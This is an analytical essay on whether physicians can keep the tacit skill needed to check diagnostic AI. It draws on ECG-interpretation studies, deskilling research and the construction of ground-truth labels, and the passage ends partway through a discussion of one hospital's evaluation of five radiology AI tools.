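# Black-Boxed Diagnostic AI and Clinical Expertise: Can Physicians Keep the Tacit Knowledge Needed to Question Automated Readings?

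## Tacit knowledge, black boxes and the question they raise

Diagnostic algorithms take in a medical image, a heart trace or a set of test results and return a finding, such as a suspected cancer or an irregular heartbeat. An assistive system gives its output to a clinician, who weighs it before deciding, while an autonomous system issues a result without a clinician's reading. When a physician reviews the output, people usually assume that the physician will notice if it is wrong. Whether that assumption can last depends on how physicians learn to read images and traces, and on what happens to that ability when a machine does most of the reading.

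A radiologist looks at a chest X-ray of a man in his sixties, sees a small round shadow low in the right lung, and decides within a few seconds that it is the man's nipple and not a tumour. If asked why, the radiologist can point out that the shadow is at the right height, has one edge sharper than the other, and has a faint match on the left. But tumours can show the same features, and the radiologist had decided before listing them. A repeat film with metal markers on the nipples would settle the matter, and part of the skill is knowing when one isn't needed. *Phenomenological analysis of diagnostic radiology* describes such readings as perception and situated judgement. On that view, the radiologist applies an understanding of the machine, the anatomy and the likely diseases all at once, rather than matching the film against remembered pictures.

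### Knowing more than one can tell

Skill of this kind is tacit knowledge, which a person gains mainly by practice and can use but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His usual example was a face, which most people can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described a student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees mostly ribs. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs, and eventually old scars, chronic infections and signs of acute disease.

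Polanyi also argued that a better textbook would not close the gap. A textbook can tell the student that a smooth edge favours a harmless nodule, but it can only explain "smooth" in further words ("evenly curved", "no spikes"), and the student has to recognise what those words apply to as well. At some point the student has to see it without further explanation. This argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but it applies to a simple recipe as much as to radiology. It shows that instructions always rely on some skill in the reader, not how much of a radiologist's skill would remain unwritten after a patient author had written down everything that could be.

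Around 1980, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, turned the idea into an account of how expertise develops. Novices follow rules that apply regardless of the situation. With experience they rely on the rules less, and as experts they see what the situation calls for without working it out. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, apply this to medicine, arguing that proficient clinicians don't run through a checklist and that recognition is first of all an act of perception. Harold Kundel and colleagues (2007) found some support for this when they tracked the eyes of nine radiologists, from beginners to experts, as they read 40 mammograms, half of them abnormal. The most proficient readers seemed to have gone furthest in developing a way of reading that starts from an impression of the whole image and is faster than searching it piece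 by piece.

The best-known evidence that writing often fails to transfer a skill comes from physics. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"). It was a modest device, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the British sociologist of science Harry Collins (1974) traced how the know-how spread. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from one. Even after a visit, the first attempt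 often failed and the visitors had to go back.

Collins gave the plainest reason half a century later, in an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) was too high and the laser did not fire. Anyone who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Written information could also make the work seem to need more precision than it did. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and one of the groups learning from it found the job impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths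 of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

How far this applies to medicine is less clear than its frequent citation suggests. Collins acknowledged that somebody might yet build the laser from published sources. Part of the difficulty was that scientists withheld information. Some of the early articles were published to claim priority, and one of the inventors' colleagues said openly that a publication never contains enough for anybody else to repeat the work. The need for a short lead could also be stated in a sentence once somebody had noticed it. Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or do not yet, set out in formulae, diagrams and instructions. *An embodied cognition based model of medical experts' tacit knowledge* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that philosophers in the tradition of Wittgenstein distinguish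 "strong" tacit knowledge, which cannot be expressed, from "weak" tacit knowledge, which can be expressed but is not. If radiologists' tacit knowledge is mostly weak, better documents could in time convey much of it.

In another respect, diagnosis is the harder case, because failures are less obvious. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so everyone in the room could tell when a copy had failed. Collins found no such clear sign of success when he studied gravitational-wave detectors, because physicists disagreed about whether any of them worked. A missed tumour is more like the detector case, since the error may not become apparent for a year or more and the radiologist may never learn of it.

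### Two meanings of "black box"

Calling a diagnostic algorithm a black box can mean two things. One is that it is opaque, so that the user, and perhaps everyone else, cannot trace how it reached its output. In *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*, the philosophers de Boer and Kudina (2022) distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is relatively opaque if some people can follow its workings and others cannot, as when the developers understand it but the cardiologist does not. It is inherently opaque if nobody can follow them. The usual example is a neural network, because even its developers cannot follow its steps from image to diagnosis.

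The remedies are different. Against relative opacity teaching helps. Developers can explain what the system learned from and why it tends towards certain inferences, although a developer without medical training may not know which facts a physician needs. No course of teaching removes inherent opacity, and a hospital then has to choose between giving up a promising tool and using one whose influence on the diagnosis nobody can reconstruct. De Boer and Kudina's concern in both cases is responsibility, since patients and colleagues expect a doctor to be able to retrace the steps to a diagnosis, at least afterwards. (The radiologist with the nipple shadow could not retrace them all either, an objection that retinal screening brings to a head.)

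The other meaning comes from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, who developed it in *Science in Action* (1987) and *Pandora's Hope* (1999). Technical work becomes black-boxed when it succeeds. People stop arguing about it, somebody builds the result into a device, and users then attend to its inputs and outputs without re-examining the steps between. One of Latour's examples was an overhead projector, which a lecturer hardly notices until it breaks down and repairers expose its many parts. In a diagnostic algorithm, the settled work includes a great deal of medical interpretation, above all the reference labels (or "ground truth"), which are the answers that experts assigned to past cases and that developers use to fit and score the program.

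A system can be a black box in one of these senses and not the other. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score for estimating the risk of stroke in people with a common heart rhythm disorder, gives two points for being 75 or older and one for high blood pressure. Anyone can follow the sum, but hardly anyone on a ward questions why age should count double, so the score is transparent and still black-boxed. A neural network whose readings radiologists dispute every day is opaque, but nobody has black-boxed it yet. The distinction matters in practice because software that explains an algorithm's output reduces only opacity. It doesn't prompt users to reconsider where the developers drew the line between diseased and healthy.

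### What the documentation offers

A user who cannot look inside the system, or has stopped looking, still has the explicit documentation: instructions for use, validation figures, descriptions of the training data, and known limits. The most common figures are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears.

Suppose a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 and also 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of its flags are false alarms. In a clinic where only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 9 of them and 99 healthy people, so only one flag in twelve is correct. Developers also choose a threshold, the score above which the program flags a case. Lowering it catches more disease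 but also causes more false alarms.

These numbers are useful to a physician for understanding the program, but they are rates across a population. As Hanhart and Zohar stress, they do not settle whether the output for a particular patient is correct. Somebody has to look at the image to find that out.

### Losing the skill, or never having it

In *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, Berzin and Topol (2025) name three ways in which handing work to an algorithm may damage that ability to look. One is deskilling, the loss of a skill that a clinician already had. For example, a radiologist might find small lung nodules unaided for twenty years, work for three years with a program that circles them, and then, when the program is down, miss nodules that would once have been obvious.

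Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill in training because a machine did the work that would have developed it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of a trainee who always gets the first differential, the list of diagnoses that might explain a patient's symptoms, from an AI and so never practises drawing one up. Natali and colleagues (2025) use a wider term, "upskilling inhibition", which covers advanced skills as well as basic ones.

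Mis-skilling is learning to make an algorithm's errors. If a program regularly mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, a trainee who learns alongside it may start making the same mistake, and keep making it after the hospital has replaced the program.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence points against it. It can occur in a single case, without any lasting loss of skill. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes its two common forms: a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, or gives up a correct judgement because the machine's recommendation differed. An example of the second is a doctor who notices a hairline fracture but signs the film off as normal because the program classified it as normal.

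Deskilling and never-skilling are hard to tell apart because a radiologist with either problem misses the nodule when the program is off. Greengrass suggests comparing how fast they improve with practice. People tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so the prediction, still unconfirmed, is that a deskilled radiologist should recover quickly and one who never had the skill should improve more slowly.

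### The argument in steps

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, remark that physicians who do not want to become "handmaidens" of diagnostic AI would have to confirm its decisions through their own deliberation. The worry is that they will gradually lose the ability to do this. This worry rests on a series of premises, each of which can be examined against evidence.

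1. Checking a reading takes tacit skill. Hanhart and Zohar argue that a clinician who has never read a fundus (the back of the eye) unaided, meaning without seeing an algorithm's output, has no standard against which to weigh the algorithm's reading. Yet some checks need only facts. De Boer and Kudina recount how oncologists in Taiwan noticed that Watson for Oncology, a treatment adviser that IBM had trained on data from a single New York hospital, leaned towards American prescribing, although Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects. A sheet of paper could have carried that warning. Hanhart and Zohar themselves hold that knowledge of where an algorithm fails is teachable, much as pharmacology is, and that clinical experience does not supply it. The premise would be in trouble if skill at unaided reading turned out to make little difference to how many of an algorithm's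 errors a clinician catches.

2. That skill comes from making readings. Doctors have nearly always learned this way, so there is not much to compare it with. Studying worked cases, or setting an algorithm's output beside the final diagnosis a few thousand times, might do as well. If trainees who learned by such routes matched the others in a test with the algorithm off, practice in making readings would not be essential.

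3. Algorithms take over the making. *Ontological deskilling* sets out the standard account, in which clinicians who delegate a task lose the repetition and correction that kept them good at it. But an assistive program that shows its output only after the clinician has recorded a reading takes nothing over. The thing to count is how many unaided readings each clinician makes in a year, before and after the program arrives. Where the number holds up, the premise is false for that clinic.

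4. Documentation does not replace the skill. Collins's lasers support this by analogy, and a trial could test it directly: give inexperienced readers a detailed account of a system's failures, with example images, and see whether they overrule its wrong outputs as reliably as practised readers do. A partial result would be informative as well. If each fuller edition of the documentation closed some of the gap, the missing knowledge would look like the length of the laser's lead, a thing that nobody had thought to write down.

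5. So oversight decays. The direct test is to follow the same clinicians over years of working with an algorithm, slip some wrong outputs in among the right ones, and count how many they catch. A steady count would tell against the conclusion even if their unaided reading had become worse. Most existing measures are less direct. In colonoscopy, for instance, researchers use the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth), and with the AI off this measures the doctor's own skill and not the doctor's oversight of the machine. The conclusion could also fail with every premise intact, because oversight need not rest on each physician separately. Some clinicians could keep up unaided reading while others specialise in working with algorithms, or a hospital could track a system's error rate statistically. Statistical tracking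 is rarer than one might hope: according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to keep evaluating the AI systems they already run.

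## Computer-read electrocardiograms

Hospitals began using computers to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) in the early 1970s, and nearly every ECG machine now prints a suggested diagnosis. Physicians have therefore had about fifty years of practice checking automated readings, far longer than in any kind of medical imaging.

An ECG records the small voltages that the heart's electrical activity produces at the skin. A nurse or technician sticks ten electrodes to the limbs and chest, and the machine combines their signals into twelve traces, or leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. In a normal beat, a small bump (the P wave) appears as the upper chambers activate, then a tall, narrow spike (the QRS complex) as the main pumping chambers activate, then a broader hump (the T wave) as those chambers recover. If the line between the spike and the T wave sits too high in certain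 leads, a coronary artery may have just closed, and the patient may need an immediate procedure to open it. Doctors call this kind of heart attack a STEMI, for ST-elevation myocardial infarction.

### From a trace to a printed statement

*Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (2021), by a Japanese task force, dates the first attempt at computer interpretation to 1960. According to *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL*, early programs either compared a new trace with stored recordings or measured the height and duration of each wave and put the measurements through a decision tree. Rule-based programs still work much like the decision-tree programs. They find the beats, mark where each wave starts and ends, compare the measurements with criteria that cardiologists have agreed on, and print the matching statement.

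One such rule concerns the QT interval, which runs from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave. A long QT interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, and several common drugs lengthen it. The interval naturally shortens when the heart speeds up, so programs correct it for heart rate. The usual correction, Bazett's formula, divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. Suppose a man's heart beats 100 times a minute, or once every 0.6 seconds, and the program measures a QT interval of 360 milliseconds. Dividing 360 by the square root of 0.6, about 0.775, gives a corrected interval of about 465 milliseconds. A common upper limit for men is 450, so the program prints "prolonged QT".

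A doctor who doubts the statement can redo the calculation. The doctor can also look up Bazett's formula, learn that it overcorrects at fast heart rates, and try Fridericia's, which uses the cube root instead. The result is 427 milliseconds, which is normal. Whether this man gets a warning therefore depends on which formula a developer chose years earlier.

The measurement is harder to check than the arithmetic, because a T wave often fades gradually into the baseline and the program has to mark where it ends. If it had marked the end 12 milliseconds earlier, about a third of a millimetre on standard ECG paper, Bazett's formula would have given a corrected QT interval of 449 milliseconds and the program would have printed no warning. Anyone can learn the arithmetic from a book, but they need some practice looking at tracings to judge where a faint wave ends.

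These programs still make many mistakes. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) judged about 39% of the automatic readings from 526 patients wrong. The error rate depends heavily on the diagnosis, the patients and what counts as an error. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019) looked only at Swedish primary care patients whom the software had diagnosed with either of these rhythm disorders, and found that 89 of the 988 diagnoses (9%) were false.

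### How the printed statement affects doctors

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, ran one of the first controlled experiments on how computer interpretations affect doctors' ECG readings. Thirty medical residents read ECGs from a set of 23, some with the computer's interpretation and some without. On average, residents identified about 55% of the findings correctly with the interpretation and 49% without it. But when the interpretation was wrong, they agreed with the error about 68% of the time. Residents who had not seen the interpretation made the same error about 35% of the time, so roughly half of the agreement was probably not due to the printout. Experiments that report only how often doctors accept a wrong suggestion can therefore overstate the computer's influence.

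Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, ran a larger experiment at a Czech university hospital. Fifteen junior cardiology fellows and fifteen fellows from other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology, each read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round they saw no suggestions. In another they saw a single suggested diagnosis, which was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs, and could confirm it or write their own. In the other round they chose from four suggestions, one of which was always right. The fellows made 9,000 readings in total and received no feedback until the end.

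When the single suggestion was correct, both groups accepted it nearly nine times in ten and were almost equally accurate. When it was wrong, the cardiology fellows accepted it 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%. The difference is consistent with skill at reading helping doctors to catch errors, but with only fifteen people in each group it could easily be chance (p = 0.13). If the difference is real, a hospital department whose program is usually right would see little of it between its skilled and unskilled readers, because it appears mainly on the cases the program gets wrong.

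The fellows' confidence was only weakly related to whether their readings were correct. The cardiology fellows remained more confident than the others even when Novotny and colleagues classed their readings as dangerously incorrect.

Both groups did better with four suggestions than with none, and Novotny and colleagues recommend that machines print several because a single answer anchors the reader. *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that applies published ECG criteria and offers the reader several possibilities. However, the experiment only weakly supports printing several suggestions. The round with four suggestions always came last, when the fellows had already seen every trace twice. It was also a multiple-choice test in which the right answer was always on the list, whereas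 a real program would sometimes print four wrong answers.

A wrong computer interpretation can also change what a doctor recommends without changing how the doctor reads the trace. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 110 residents one ECG and a short description of the patient, with or without an erroneous computer interpretation. Both groups read the trace in much the same way, yet 30% of those who had seen the error recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the rest. The gap remained among residents who read the trace as showing a lack of blood supply, at 54% compared with 25%. The study used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. But it suggests that a hospital that checked only how its doctors read ECGs could miss the computer's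 effect on patients.

On average, computer reports seem to help. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), 892 people read 30 ECGs, then read the same 30 in a different order with the computer's report. Accuracy rose by 15.1%, and the average reading took 52 seconds less. Medical students gained most (19.9%) and cardiology fellows least (10.9%). Because everyone had already seen the traces once before getting the report, familiarity may explain part of the gain in accuracy and perhaps much of the time saved.

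*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) reports that physicians in everyday practice changed about 30% of the automated readings across 159,630 ECGs. They made more changes outside normal working hours and when the heart rate was abnormal, which suggests they were not simply accepting the program's output. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of readings, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The most senior group, with over 36 years, changed only 28.4%, so the rate did not simply rise with experience. Not every change corrects an error, since a physician may reword a correct statement or replace it with a wrong one.

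The Swedish records come closer to measuring oversight, because the researchers knew which diagnoses were false. Primary care physicians left 36 of the 89 false diagnoses (about 40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients unnecessarily received anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting and can cause serious bleeding. The count relies on patient records, covers one program, and leaves out patients whose rhythm disorder the software failed to detect.

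### How well doctors read without help

The best summary of unaided skill is a systematic review, described in NEJM Journal Watch, of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Medical students interpreted 42% of ECGs correctly, residents 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology fellows 75%. The studies used different tests, so the gaps between the groups are approximate. Training helped, but median accuracy afterwards was only 67%.

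These averages hide large differences between diagnoses. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* (2025), 92.1% of 76 health professionals recognised a common kind of STEMI at the front of the heart, but only 60.5% recognised one at the back and 38.2% recognised a blockage of the left main coronary artery. The AI application correctly identified all eight kinds of trace in the test, but these are a small fraction of the kinds a cardiologist sees.

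Practice seems to matter for reading ECGs well. The American standards described in *Isolated T Wave Inversion in Lead aVL* are 500 supervised readings in initial training and 100 a year afterwards to stay competent. *Predictors of ECG Interpretation Proficiency in Healthcare Professionals* (2023), with 1,206 participants and a mean score of 56.4%, found higher scores among people who read more than ten ECGs a week. That is over 500 a year, more than five times the maintenance standard. Better readers may choose jobs that involve more ECGs, which could also explain the difference. A count of readings also does not distinguish doctors who study the trace first from those who read the printed statement first and then find reasons to agree with it, although only the former are practising unaided reading.

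No study appears to show that automated reading has made doctors worse at reading ECGs. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 for studies of how doctors perform without AI after a period of using it. The only study with direct evidence of a loss of skill concerned colonoscopy. Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not aim to find every one, so the search may have missed some.

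The absence of evidence is a poor guide to whether the loss has happened, because the question is now hard to study. ECG programs had spread through hospitals long before researchers started worrying about deskilling, and there is no comparable score from residents who trained in 1965 to set against the 56% scored by residents today. The low scores could reflect deskilling or never-skilling, or it could be that ECGs are difficult and most doctors were never very good at reading them. A hospital could still learn something useful by hiding the computer's printed statement from half of its trainees until they had recorded their own reading, then testing all the trainees unaided after a year or two.

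### Findings that no reader can see

A doctor can check a rule-based program's reading either by following its steps, as with the QT interval, or by looking at the trace to see whether the answer fits. A neural network develops its own way of sorting traces by adjusting itself to labelled examples, so a doctor can't follow its steps but can usually still check its answer against the trace. If a network reports atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist who has no idea how it reached that answer can still see whether the beats are irregular and the P waves missing.

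Looking at the ECG does not help doctors check some newer computer findings, such as a low ejection fraction. The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat, and a low one means the heart is pumping weakly. Doctors normally measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes human readers as poorly equipped to see the subtle waveform patterns associated with early changes of this kind. An ECG can look normal to an expert when the heart is already pumping weakly.

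In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ECGs from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients who had also had echocardiograms. The label for each ECG was a measurement from the echocardiogram rather than a cardiologist's opinion of the trace, so the network could learn something that cardiologists did not know. Tested on 52,870 other patients, it detected ejection fractions of 35% or less with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

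The worry about losing a skill does not arise here in its usual form, because nobody had the skill to begin with. When the network flags a normal-looking trace, a cardiologist with thirty years of experience is in the same position as a first-year resident. Either can ask about breathlessness and swollen ankles, but they need an echocardiogram to settle the matter. Performing and reading that scan still takes human skill, though at a later stage and from a different person.

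Checking by another test is more reliable than checking by eye, but it is expensive and tends to catch false positives, not missed cases. Suppose 1,000 people have an ECG and 20 of them have an ejection fraction of 35% or less. At the accuracy Attia and colleagues measured, the network would flag about 17 of the 20, along with about 140 people with a higher ejection fraction. Doctors would need to arrange 157 scans to find the 17. The three people it missed would be among 843 with a negative result, few of whom would have a scan unless they developed symptoms.

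In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao and colleagues (2021) randomised 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients between them, to receive a neural network's readings of their patients' electrocardiograms or not. Teams with the readings diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients within three months, against 1.6% for the others, so the network helped find people whom usual care was missing. But only about half of the patients it flagged had an echocardiogram, even when their doctors could see the result.

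A normal scan may not prove the network wrong. In Attia's study, patients whose hearts were pumping normally were about four times as likely to develop a low ejection fraction later if the network had flagged them, so some of its apparent false alarms may have been early warnings. A doctor with a flagged ECG and a normal scan must decide whether the network was wrong or early, and may not find out for years.

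### What clinicians hope for and fear

While developing their own ECG algorithm, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians, from junior doctors to consultants, for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025). Most of the clinicians distrusted the programs they already had. One called them "wildly inaccurate", and several had learned early in their training to ignore the printed interpretation. A few used it cautiously, to compare with their own findings.

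The computer's reading is hard to ignore. A junior doctor remembered being terrified when a patient's ECG had "STEMI" printed at the top and the doctor couldn't find the STEMI. The doctor may well have been right, but inexperienced doctors have little basis for overruling a machine that reports a heart attack. In the experiments, residents and fellows followed wrong suggestions often enough to lower their accuracy, whatever they may have thought of computers. This is automation bias, which also affects people who read mammograms, and a general warning not to trust the machine does not seem to protect much against it.

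The same clinicians were hopeful about newer AI, and most did not mind whether they could follow its reasoning as long as it was accurate. Some pointed out that current programs are already black boxes because they do not show users how they reach their readings, and that an experienced doctor's gut feeling is not very transparent either. One said there is no time to study an explanation in an emergency.

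They did like displays that coloured the relevant part of the trace, partly because a trainee could learn from them. One anaesthetist remarked that seeing a highlighted area automatically gave the conclusion more weight. This also calls for caution, because a program can highlight part of a trace and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me*, compared ECGs with no support, with markings on the trace, and with a suggested diagnosis. Readers were most accurate with the diagnosis, but both kinds of support reduced their sense of autonomy. A hospital that wants doctors to do more of the reading themselves may therefore have to choose markings over a suggested diagnosis and give up some accuracy now.

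The 23 feared that doctors would stop practising interpretation and that those who trained with AI from the start would lose certain skills. None feared losing their job to AI. One was resigned to the loss of skills and thought that medicine always loses some as technology develops. That is true of some skills, and whether it matters here depends on whether anything else can catch the machine's errors.

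*Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with 12 Stockholm physicians, several of whom suggested treating AI output like a laboratory result. None of them had yet used a neural network for ECGs, but all used blood tests such as troponin, a marker of heart damage, without being able to explain the chemistry. One accepted a bare number from a blood test but wanted firmer evidence before believing an AI that suggested atrial fibrillation. That seems reasonable, since a doctor can look for atrial fibrillation on the trace.

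The laboratory comparison fits better for a finding that nobody can see, but following it would require more of hospitals than it may seem. Doctors can rely on a troponin result because laboratory staff regularly run samples of known concentration through the analyser and investigate when the results drift. Hospitals using an ECG network would similarly have to send a random sample of patients for echocardiograms, including some whom the network had cleared. One of the Stockholm physicians proposed instead that no AI result should count until a doctor had weighed it against the rest of the clinical information and signed it. A signature establishes who is responsible, and the doctor may notice that the result does not fit the patient's symptoms. But many people with a weak heart have no symptoms yet, so the doctor would have nothing to check their results against.

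## How expert judgement is built into a diagnostic algorithm

The network that detects weak hearts on an ECG learned from ultrasound measurements, but most algorithms that read medical images learn from doctors' answers to earlier cases. Those doctors' judgement is therefore part of the product before any hospital buys it. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, call "ground truth" a black-box term because it covers a long series of decisions about whom to include, what to record and whose opinion counts. Developers could have made each decision differently, and the physician who receives a reading usually sees none of them.

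### Categories, cases and labels

Developers first decide which answers the algorithm can give. For *Invisible to Machines*, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) spent 18 months following radiologists, some of whom used a chest X-ray tool with 12 categories of finding. An Indian team had designed it mainly to detect tuberculosis, which is common in India. On one X-ray, the tool labelled cavities in the lung as tuberculosis, but a junior radiologist ruled that out after reading the patient's history and the emergency doctor's notes. On another, a radiologist saw a bronchial syndrome, a general pattern of airway disease, but the tool had no category for it and classified the image as normal.

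Next, developers select cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases photographed by patients. All three dermatologists considered the photographs good enough to grade in only 318. Excluding cases with problems in the stored labels left 78. The dermatologists were less confident about these than about the 240 left out, which suggests that the remaining cases were harder. A different filter could just as easily have left the easy ones. Unlike the benchmark, a clinic also has to deal with patients whose photographs nobody could grade.

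Someone then has to label each image with its findings. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the largest chest X-ray collections take their labels from radiologists' written reports, using simple text-processing rules. But radiologists write reports to help other doctors decide what to do. One radiologist whom Anichini and colleagues observed saw no need to mention a harmless calcification in a 75-year-old, and another radiologist left out tiny nodules to avoid alarming the referring doctor. A program that reads only the report cannot distinguish a finding the radiologist left out from one that was not there.

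The wording of radiologists' reports also needs interpretation. *CheXpert* (2019), which describes a large collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, suggests that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) often mean it is the most likely finding, not that they are unsure.

### Two votes to one

When several experts label the same images, they disagree on some of them, but developers usually want one answer for each image. Suppose three radiologists check 1,000 chest X-rays for pneumonia. They agree on 800 and split two to one on the other 200. If the developers store only the majority's answer for each image, nobody who opens the file can tell which 200 the radiologists disagreed on.

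A model that reproduces every stored answer scores 100%. The three radiologists cast 200 dissenting votes, about 67 each, so their average score is 93.3%. The developers could truthfully say that their model outperformed the experts, although on each contested image it only gave the answer that two of the three had chosen.

The stored answers also depend on who was on the panel. Suppose any qualified radiologist has a two-in-three chance of giving the majority's answer on a contested image. A new panel of three would then have a 20 in 27 chance, or about 74%, of reaching the same majority, so it would reverse about 52 of the 200 contested labels. If the other 800 labels stayed the same, the unchanged model's score would fall from 100% to about 95%.

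Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, tested a similar calculation on 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when the five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when they had split three to two. A coin toss would have matched the majority about half the time, so contested images do little to distinguish good readers from poor ones. An adjudicator doesn't remove the problem, because a different adjudicator might have decided differently.

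Some disagreements occur because one radiologist overlooked something obvious, such as a patch of pneumonia, and the majority vote corrects the mistake. But the stored label looks the same whether the vote corrected a mistake or settled an ambiguous case.

Developers can discard radiologists' uncertainty even before taking a majority vote. For part of the Stanford collection, three radiologists could mark each finding as present, uncertain but likely, uncertain but unlikely, or absent. According to *CheXpert*, the developers then converted "likely" to yes and "unlikely" to no, took the majority, and called the result a "strong ground truth". If two radiologists marked a finding as likely and the third marked it absent, the image counted as positive, just as it would if all three were sure the finding was present.

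### Training and the alarm threshold

A network trained to match only yes-or-no labels may become overconfident. *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (2022) cites research in which majority-vote labels produced overconfident models of skin disease. Developers can avoid some of this overconfidence by storing two yes votes out of three as 0.67 instead of 1. *On the Effect of Inter-observer Variability for a Reliable Estimation of Uncertainty* (2018) reports that networks trained on every expert's separate outlines of a structure reflected the experts' disagreement better than networks trained on merged outlines, and were just as accurate.

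The trained network gives each image a score, and the developers set the threshold for flagging it. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have a disease. With a threshold of 0.5, the program flags 40 of them and 95 healthy people. At 0.3, it flags 47 of them and 285 healthy people. The lower threshold finds seven more patients but raises 190 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on facts that aren't in the images: how dangerous a delay would be, how unpleasant the follow-up test is, and how many staff the clinic has to carry it out.

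Published reports often give the AUC, or "area under the curve", which summarises performance across all possible thresholds and so leaves out the choice of threshold. It equals the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect program has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A program with an excellent AUC can still have a threshold that is wrong for a particular clinic.

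### Five tools at one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed doctors as they discovered how much such figures depended on judgement. From January to November 2019, the researchers studied the radiology department of a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside, as it considered five AI tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The 23 managers in the study were mostly radiologists who still read images themselves.

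The managers began with the published accuracy figures and the labellers' qualifications, and both looked good. When they then tried the tools on Urbanside's own cases and compared the outputs with labels from its radiologists, all five tools did worse than expected.

| Tool | Developers' labels | Reported score | Urbanside's labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlining | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91 | One senior neuroradiologist | Went forward |
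| Bone age | Average of three paediatric radiologists | 0.99 | Average of two paediatric radiologists | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | Diagnoses by four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Consensus of two chest radiologists | Went forward |
| Mammogram reading | Biopsy within 120 days | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist | Undecided |
| Breast ultrasound | Pathology or one-year follow-up | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist | Undecided |

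The scores are AUCs, except for the brain tumour tool's, which measure how far its outlines overlapped with the experts'.

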